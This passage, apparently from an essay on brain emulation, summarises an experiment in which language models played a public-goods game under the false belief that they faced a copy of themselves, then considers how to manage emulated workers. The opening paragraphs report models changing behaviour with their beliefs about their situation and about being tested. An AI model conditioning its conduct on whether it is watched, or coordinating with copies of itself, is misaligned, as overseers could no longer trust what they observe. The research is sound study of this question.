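Language models can also show how a system behaves when it believes it has met its own copy. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player receives 10 points a round and may put any number of them into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player got back only 0.8 points for each point given. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by keeping everything, but both do better if both give than if neither does.

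Some models were told that their opponent was "another AI agent", while others were given their own name as the opponent's. The second message was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. The table shows how the average contribution changed when a model was told it was playing itself. In the second experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasons.

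| Instruction to both players | Experiment | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the common good first | First | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Put the common good first | Second | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Put your own score first | First | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Put your own score first | Second | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, models with selfish instructions gave more when they were told they were playing themselves, which makes sense if they expected the opponent to match them. But models with cooperative instructions gave less, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that copies will trust one another. Most of these effects nearly vanished in the second experiment, and some changed direction. Repeated reminders may be part of the reason, since at one point in the first experiment Sonnet 4 complained about "the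 SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and of whom it was playing.

These results apply only partly to emulated people. They show that a system's behaviour can change with its beliefs about its situation, even when its weights stay the same, and a person's behaviour can surely change in this way too. An emulated engineer would also have good reason to suspect she was being tested, because she would know that a laboratory could restart her any number of times. But the size and direction of the effects are poor predictors of what she would do. The models had only a name to identify with, whereas two copies of the engineer would remember the same childhood and might recognise each other within a minute.

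### Keeping the copy's world familiar

The director could try to make the engineer's new life less strange, instead of trying to predict how the engineer would behave in it.

The director could introduce the changes gradually, starting with one copy at human speed. He would then need to predict only one small step at a time, using the copy's conduct at the previous step as evidence. This is a sensible way to manage the risk, but after the first step he would be relying on observations of the copy rather than on the engineer's record. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also think it would be much more destabilising if computing power were easy to steal. The director would need secure computers too, because a thief with the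 engineer's file could run it in any circumstances.

A familiar virtual office might also help. Hanson expects most emulations to work in virtual surroundings that people today would recognise. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) describes a simulated world so rich that an emulated person seems to be living among many other people. That would preserve much more of the engineer's old life, but Kent's emulations cannot affect anything outside their world, so they could never sign a report for a client. Hanson also says that intelligent simulated companions would usually be too expensive. If the engineer had died after a long illness, she might also wonder why she was suddenly back at her desk.

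Restarting the copy every morning would prevent slow changes, including the inflexibility that Hanson expects in minds after a few centuries. But it wouldn't remove a disposition that the engineer already had, and it would create a new circumstance, because a copy that will be deleted at five o'clock won't be there when its mistake comes to light. Owners who wanted their copies to learn on the job would also have a reason to abandon daily restarts.

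A ban on editing has a similar weakness. Hanson thinks people will understand brains too poorly to reorganise them usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. But the owners Shulman describes wouldn't need to understand brains. They could try thousands of random alterations, delete the copies that became confused or ill, and keep the few that worked better. The director could promise never to do this, but the promise would bind only him, and the firm might one day sell the file.
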